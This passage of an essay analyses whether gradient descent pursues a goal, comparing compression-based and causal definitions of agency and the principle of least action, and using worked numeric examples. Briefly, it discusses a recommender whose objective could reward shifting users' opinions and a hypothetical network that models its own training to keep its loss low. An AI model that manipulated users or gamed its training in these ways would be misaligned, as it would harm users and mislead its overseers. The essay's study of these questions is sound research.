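At the point (1, 0), the spring moves in the direction (0, 2), while steepest descent on E with ordinary distance would go in the direction (−4, 1). The spring's motion counts as steepest descent on E if the metric is the matrix with rows (9, −2) and (−2, ½), where the 9 could be any number above 8. The number of free entries grows quickly with the number of parameters. By Shoji and colleagues' general formula for such metrics, a single step with 1,000 parameters leaves 499,500 entries undetermined. They also calculate the least distorted metric for a given update, measuring distortion by the ratio of the metric's largest eigenvalue to its smallest (how unevenly it weighs different directions). That ratio is 66 for the spring at (1, 0)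 and 1 for gradient descent on L, and only functions with the same downhill directions as L can also have a ratio of 1. Minimizing distortion would therefore be one way to single out L and increasing functions of L, if we accept the coordinates in which the code stores the parameters.

At the origin, where the spring comes to rest, no metric works for any twice-differentiable Lyapunov function, because the paths spiral inwards. *Characterisation of Gradient Flows for a Given Functional* (Brooks and Maas, 2022) gives the exact conditions, under mild assumptions, for a smooth metric that includes the rest points. The function must fall wherever the system moves, the system must rest wherever the function is flat, and close to each rest point a single scalar product must relate the system's motion to the curvature of the function. Spirals fail the last condition, so requiring a system to be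 a gradient system everywhere does rule some systems out. But a spring with friction satisfies the weaker version, which leaves out the rest points, so meeting that version is poor evidence of a goal.

### The loss written in the code

L does have one advantage over all these rivals, because a programmer wrote it down before the run. Nobody could have tailored it to the behaviour the way we tailored E.

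This appeal can still count as compression if the observer already has the training program, because we can then measure description length conditional on that program. Suppose the program defines 256 names, so that pointing to one of them takes 8 bits. Identifying the function in the goal "lower `loss`" then takes 8 bits, while each rival goal requires a formula and perhaps a metric as well. But pointing to the function that performs the update, which is in the same program, also takes 8 bits. Knowing the code helps us choose among goals, but it doesn't make the agent description shorter than the device description.

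Using the code in this way also requires us to interpret it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She would do the same whether she wants to win money and believes that her cards are better, or wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and believes from his confident manner that he has the stronger hand. If we could read her algorithm, we might find that it calls when it estimates from the cards that she will probably win, or that it calls when it estimates from Bob's behaviour that she will probably lose. Either finding would seem to tell us what she wants, but only if the names in the algorithm mean what they appear to mean.

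Observing more behaviour could help with Alice, since the two algorithms would act differently in other hands, but it couldn't help with gradient descent. One programmer might define `loss` and subtract its gradient, while another defines `reward` as minus the same function and adds its gradient. The two programs take identical steps on every possible input, so no test of behaviour could tell them apart. Yet if the name in the code decides the goal, the first program's goal is a low loss and the second's is a high reward. If we ignore names and look at which function supplies the gradient, we are relying on how the program works inside. That may be a sensible criterion, but it is closer to Kenton and colleagues' causal definition than to a comparison of description lengths.

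The function called `loss` may not be the whole story even then. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, using a line in the optimizer instead of a term in the loss:

θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + λθ)

With L = (θ − 10)²/2 and λ = 0.25, training settles at θ = 8, where the loss is 2. It has minimized L + λθ²/2, which no line of the program defines. (The modified losses that correct for finite steps are further candidates of this kind.)

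If the programmer's intention determines the goal, the goal probably isn't the training loss L. Vastola and colleagues describe the training loss as typically only a proxy for the test loss, the loss on new data, which they call "the true optimization target". We could attribute that target to gradient descent by adding a belief that the training data represent new data perfectly, but this would make the description longer without changing the steps. And if the test loss starts to rise while the training loss is still falling, gradient descent continues, and an engineer who wants a low test loss has to stop the run.

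## What does a near-tie say about calling training a goal-pursuer?

The two descriptions of gradient descent predict equally well when the record holds only directions, and they also do so for step sizes if the goal is the exact one, a low straight-line loss plus a step cost. Only a few symbols separate their lengths. But the exact goal is hardly what people mean when they say that training pursues a low loss. (The worked numbers and the applications to gradient descent below are original, except those credited to a source.)

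### What a posterior of one half means

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds someone held before seeing the data by the Bayes factor:

odds of "agent" after the data = Bayes factor × odds of "agent" before the data

A Bayes factor of 1 leaves an observer's probability where it started, whether that was 50% or 1%. The posterior of one half for the 25 downward steps is therefore just the prior that Orseau and colleagues give each mixture.

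Observing more steps of gradient descent doesn't help settle a posterior of one half, though more data normally would. A run of 1,000 downward steps has a probability of 1/1001 under both mixtures. The update rule and the exact goal also lead to the same step from every parameter setting on every smooth loss, so no ordinary run could distinguish them.

Orseau and colleagues assume that either the agent mixture or the device mixture explains any record, and their two probabilities add up to 1. This makes sense for rival hypotheses, but these two may not be rivals. Suppose someone sees the numbers 8, 14 and 22 and gives equal prior odds to "the source produces even numbers" and "the source produces numbers divisible by two". Bayes' rule gives each a probability of 50%, although the two claims are equivalent and anyone who believes one should believe the other just as firmly.

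Similarly, one function can appear in both mixtures, once as a rule and once as a goal. Both copies fit the data equally well, so the posterior depends on the function's prior weight in each mixture. This is how adding one symbol to the invented language could reverse the verdict. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and one can read it as advice about which description to use. A tie is then harmless, because either description will do.

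### Two descriptions of a thrown ball

Physicists have long had pairs of descriptions like this. Suppose someone throws a ball with a mass of 1 kilogram straight up and it lands 2 seconds later. With gravity rounded to 10 metres per second squared, Newton's law gives a peak height of 5 metres. The principle of least action selects the same flight by comparing it with flights that never happen. For every path that starts and ends on the ground at the right times, take the kinetic energy minus the potential energy at each moment and add it up over the flight. The total is the action. For parabolas with peak height h it comes to

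S = (4/3)(h² − 10h)

This is 0 for a ball that stays on the ground, −25 for a peak of 2.5 metres, −33.3 for 5 metres and −25 again for 7.5. The ball takes the path with the lowest value. (In general the action only has to be stationary, meaning that small changes to the path leave it almost unchanged.)

This can easily sound purposeful. *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015) remarks that the system seems to "choose" its path, and that the principle relies on a notion of possibilities. Leibniz accepted both final causes, which explain a thing by the end it serves, and efficient causes, which explain it by what brings it about. According to *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), he held that every fact can be explained in both ways, and that final causes help with prediction in optics. He also linked final causes to admiration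 for the works of God, so he presumably attributed the purpose he saw in optics to God rather than to the light ray.

*Between Laws and Models* argues that the principle of least action doesn't oblige anyone to believe in purposes, and it does so without relying on a general objection to final causes. The principle can be used to derive the Euler–Lagrange differential equations, which are equivalent to it in the cases the work considers. Those equations can be read in terms of efficient causes, and that reading is at least as good as the purposive one. The argument doesn't show that there are no purposes.

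The same argument applies to gradient descent. Setting the slope of the one-step objective to zero gives the update rule, which depends only on the current gradient. If anything, the one-step objective suggests purpose less strongly than least action does, because least action refers to where the ball ends up and the one-step objective has no final state. Vastola and colleagues' multi-step version is closer to the physics. Apart from its discount factor, it is an action in which −kL replaces potential energy, and their equation for the best path is the Euler–Lagrange equation.

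Physics also gives a reason not to make too much of an agent description that is shorter, because an optimization principle can be the shorter description of something that has no goal. According to *A Sharper Image* (2020), Richard Feynman analysed three almost equivalent formulations of the law of gravitation, by forces, by local fields and by least action. Physicists don't treat these as rival hypotheses. Least action also covers electrodynamics, relativity and quantum physics, so it may well be the most economical statement of all these laws. Yet few people conclude that fields have aims.

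Engineers chose the update rule because it tends to lower the loss, whereas we know of no engineer who chose gravity. But this purpose belongs to the engineers, much as the purpose Leibniz saw in physical laws belonged to God.

### Relative to a frame

One response is that the tie shows agency has always depended on the observer. Abel and colleagues start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to that goal. They argue that the observer must make a commitment before checking each condition, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

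Gradient descent leaves room for disagreement on every one. The boundary may or may not include the code that computes the gradient. If it doesn't, the step arguably originates outside the system, with the gradient. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock, so the observer needs some principle for discarding empty goals. A new gradient produces a new step, which counts as adaptation if any change in output does. Under a stricter standard, gradient descent is a fixed function because the same gradient always produces the same step.

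The weakest point in Abel and colleagues' view is that it leaves open how to choose a frame. Physicists have rules for converting one observer's velocities into another's, but nobody has such rules for agency. Without them, "it depends on the frame" applies to a person as much as to gradient descent, so it can't explain why the person is an easy case and gradient descent a hard one. A natural repair is to look at how far reasonable frames agree. A person is an agent under nearly all of them, whereas for gradient descent, listing one unused action can change the result.

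*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* denies that any such measure is objective. It gives the example of a mouse in a grid with a black hole in place of the cheese. Every move ends in the same place, so random movement looks the same as optimal pursuit of the black hole, and whether the mouse counts as pursuing it depends on how someone sets up the model. Gradient descent has the same problem on a perfectly flat loss, where it stands still and standing still gives the same loss as any other move.

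Still, a measurement that depends on the choice of model can be objective once the model is fixed. Anyone who applies the same code to the same 25 steps will get 4.7 bits. The paper allows for treating such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions prominently.

### An optional stance

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) treat mechanisms and goals as two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour of the same system, not as competing explanations. They regard the goal explanation as a perspective that an observer can choose whether to adopt.

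In McGregor and colleagues' framework, the observer imagines an environment that includes a success event, and checks whether the system's policy maximizes the chance that success occurs at least once. The imagined environment represents the beliefs and goals the observer attributes to the system, and need not resemble the real one. They prove that a policy is the *unique* best policy for some such environment exactly when it is deterministic. To show that every deterministic policy qualifies, they use an environment where any departure from the policy immediately makes success impossible, which is the same construction as the contrived utility function.

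The theorem covers gradient descent because gradient descent is deterministic when the gradient is an input, and computers store numbers to finite precision. The theorem also covers a program that always outputs zero. If the boundary includes a truly random choice of mini-batches, no environment makes gradient descent uniquely best, because some fixed way of choosing the batches would always do at least as well.

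Another of their results is that if a policy is optimal for one imagined environment, then after new input it is optimal for an updated one. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system also assumes, oddly, that it hasn't succeeded yet. This counts against describing gradient descent as a minimizer that *believes* the loss is a straight line. In the one-parameter example, a system with that belief would see a slope of 10 and expect 10 again after the first step. It would then see 9 and 8.1, and Bayes' rule would remove the belief, but gradient descent carries on as before. A system could believe throughout the run that each slope is unrelated to the last, but then it wouldn't believe it was moving around on a loss at all.

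If an observer may treat every deterministic system as an agent, that permission gives no particular reason to treat gradient descent as one. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others, and they suspect that limits on memory and computation may provide this distinction. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), they also question whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents in the way that Orseau and colleagues propose. But McGregor and colleagues' theorem concerns which goals fit a behaviour, regardless of their length, so it is only a weak objection to a test that penalizes long goals.

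### Giving the tie to the mechanism

Someone who wants a yes-or-no answer could classify a system as a "device" by default and call it an "agent" only if describing it in terms of goals saves some minimum number of bits, roughly as Kosoy's measure does. In Bayesian terms, requiring a saving of 10 bits is equivalent to setting prior odds of about 1,000 to 1 against "agent".

For gradient descent, there is a decent reason to require the goal description to beat the mechanistic one by a margin. Nobody doubts that the computer executes the update rule, whereas the goal is an addition to that account. And if a fault reverses each step, the rule the computer is executing still gives correct predictions, while the goal of a low loss does not. Without such reasons, the requirement would look like a prejudice, since one could just as well require the mechanistic description to win by a margin.

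A default of this kind misjudges agents that have had little chance to show what they want. If a person presses one of two buttons once, the agent description can beat blind guessing by at most 1 bit, so a 10-bit requirement would classify the person as a device. Too little evidence can't explain the near-tie for gradient descent, because a training run can last for millions of steps. When both descriptions get the same kind of error rate, the margin doesn't grow with more steps.

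### A matter of degree

It may also be a mistake to expect a yes-or-no answer. The score that MacDermott and colleagues use is a matter of degree, and gradient descent gets the maximum when scored with the exact goal, 200 bits for the 25 step sizes. On the same record, the goal description's margin over the update rule is about zero. Both numbers are correct, but the first only rules out chance, so even an answer in degrees depends on which rival description is used for comparison.

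In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues divide agency into eight dimensions and don't combine them into a single score. Gradient descent rates higher on some than on others.

| Dimension | Gradient descent |
|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | A vast number of possible steps, but only one for any given gradient |
| Influence | Sets every trainable weight |
| Speed of adaptation | Responds to a new loss at the next step |
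| Effectiveness of adaptation | Depends on the learning rate: in the example, 15 steps after the minimum moves to 20, the parameter is at 16.6 |
| Robustness | Adapts only to changes that reach the derivative |
| Retargetability | Works with any loss that has a usable gradient |
| Coherence | Keeps to one loss over a full-batch run, but follows a slightly different one for each mini-batch |
| Self-preservation | None |

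The profile helps explain why people disagree. Someone impressed by retargetability will see something like an agent, while someone who looks for self-preservation will see a tool. But the profile doesn't settle the disagreement, because nobody has said how to weigh the dimensions against each other. The post's comparison of AlphaGo with humans has the same problem, since AlphaGo is more coherent but has far fewer degrees of freedom.

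### Would it adapt if its actions had other effects?

Kenton and colleagues turn their causal definition of an agent into an experiment, which involves changing what a system's actions do, making sure the system can learn of the change, and seeing whether its way of choosing actions changes too.

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If icier squares made the mouse slip three times out of four, going left would succeed 70% of the time, and a mouse that knew about the ice would go left.

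In the formal version, every variable has a mechanism, the rule by which it depends on its causes. The mouse's choice counts as a decision if two conditions hold:

- Its rule changes when the mechanism behind the outcome changes (for example, when the cheese is more often on the left).
- That response disappears once the choice no longer affects anything.

The second condition is there to exclude systems that respond to a change for reasons unrelated to what their actions achieve.

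A single step of gradient descent can be treated as the possible decision, with the mapping from parameters to steps as its rule and the loss as the outcome. A new loss gives a new rule, so gradient descent meets the first condition. If someone freezes the parameters, steps have no effect, but ordinary code still computes the slope at the current setting and outputs −η times that slope, with a different result for each loss. Because the rule still responds to the loss when the step can't change anything, gradient descent fails the second condition, and the step isn't a decision.

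Code that differentiates the loss with respect to its own *output* passes. With frozen parameters, the output makes no difference to the loss, so the derivative is zero and the procedure outputs zero whatever the loss is. On every normal run the two programs take identical steps. A compression test that sees only normal runs must score them equally, while the causal test makes one an agent and the other not. (The proof that the method finds the right decisions assumes that agents always make the best available choice. Gradient descent doesn't, so this is a looser use of the test.)

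The ordinary program receives clues that something has changed, which weakens a possible objection that it never had a fair chance to adapt. Kenton and colleagues require that the system can find out about the change, and gradient descent can do so only through the gradient. When a fault reverses the program's steps at 3.49, the slopes it receives afterwards are 3.84, 4.22 and 4.64, rising when they ought to fall. A system that compared each slope with the one before could detect the fault, but plain gradient descent keeps no record of earlier slopes.

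The answer changes again if the system is the entire training process and the decision is what the trained network does. A reinforcement learning process passes the test, even though its frozen policy generally doesn't. Kenton and colleagues accept that such results depend on which variables the model includes. Their example is an actor-critic system, in which an actor picks actions using a critic's reward predictions. This system counts as two agents with different objectives in a detailed model but as one agent in a coarser model.

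| System | Compression test | Causal test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Near-tie | Not an agent, unless the system includes its designers |
| Trained chess network | Agent, if the rival is a list of weights | Generally not an agent |
| Gradient descent, derivative taken at the parameters | Near-tie | Not an agent |
| Gradient descent, derivative taken through the effect of its output | Near-tie | Agent |

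Compression favours the trained network as a candidate for agency, while the causal test favours the training process that produced it. Neither is wrong about the facts, because a frozen network can have a mechanism that takes long to describe and a goal that can be stated briefly, yet be unable to adjust when its actions have new effects.

### What the phrase gets right and wrong

"Training pursues a low loss" can be useful whatever the verdict on agency. It supports several correct expectations:

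- Changing the loss will usually change the outcome to suit the new loss.
- Runs with different random starting weights will usually all end with a low loss.
- If there is a way to lower the loss that the designers overlooked, training may well find it.

A content recommender shows why the last of these matters. Researchers worried that a system rewarded for clicks would push users towards extreme views, because that would make their clicks easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, and its proponents concluded that this system would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found a gap in this reasoning. If the designers build the user model from past clicks, shifts in people's opinions affect its predictions and therefore the policy that training produces. An objective can depend on something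 its designers meant to leave out, and the outcome will tend to follow the objective.

The phrase misleads when it suggests abilities that a person with the same aim would have:

- Foresight. A person might accept a higher loss now to reach a lower one later. Gradient descent sometimes raises the loss, but only because its step was too long.
- Leaving a local minimum for a better one. In the two-valley loss, runs that settle in the shallower valley stay there. Noise or momentum can carry a run over a ridge, but the depth of the valley on the other side plays no part in that.
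- Protecting the loss from edits. Someone who cared about the old loss would object to a new one. Gradient descent follows the new one at the next step.

Gradient descent can even undermine the loss it is minimizing. Suppose an engineer makes the scale of the loss trainable, so that L = cθ²/2, with c starting at 1 and θ at 10. The slope with respect to c is 50, so one step at a learning rate of 0.1 takes c from 1 to −4. From then on, the loss falls as θ moves away from zero. Gradient descent follows the derivative for every trainable parameter, so it doesn't distinguish doing well on the loss from altering it. MacDermott and colleagues make a milder version of this point about satellite navigation and content recommenders, which they consider somewhat goal-directed although neither has any drive to preserve itself.

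### Why the trained network need not want a low loss

Even if gradient descent did count as pursuing a low loss, that goal would belong to the training procedure, not to the network it changes. A photo classifier in use receives pictures without labels, so nothing computes a loss, and the classifier has no input for one. Kenton and colleagues note that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, but a product's goal can still differ from its maker's. A thermostat's designers may want to sell thermostats, while the only goal anyone would attribute to the thermostat is controlling the temperature.

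A low training loss also fits many different networks. Suppose every cat in the training photos is orange and nothing else is. A network that detects cats and a network that detects orange both reach the lowest possible loss, and they give different answers only on images such as a black cat or a pumpkin. We can't tell which one training has produced by describing training as the pursuit of a low loss. A network that modelled its own training and chose its answers to keep the loss down would also reach a low loss, so such a network is possible, but the low loss isn't evidence that training has produced one. We would have to study the network itself to find out. The agent description of the chess network did well because the goal of winning helped to predict its moves, not because its training loss was low.

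Looking at the weights may not reveal the training objective either. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports an experiment with up to 1,000 small linear networks, each trained on one of two simple classification tasks. The experiment tested whether a second classifier could identify each network's task from its raw weights. With enough networks for a reliable test, neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers did better than chance. This is limited evidence because, as the paper acknowledges, the failure might come from the classifiers used. Running the networks on examples from both tasks would probably have told them apart quite easily.
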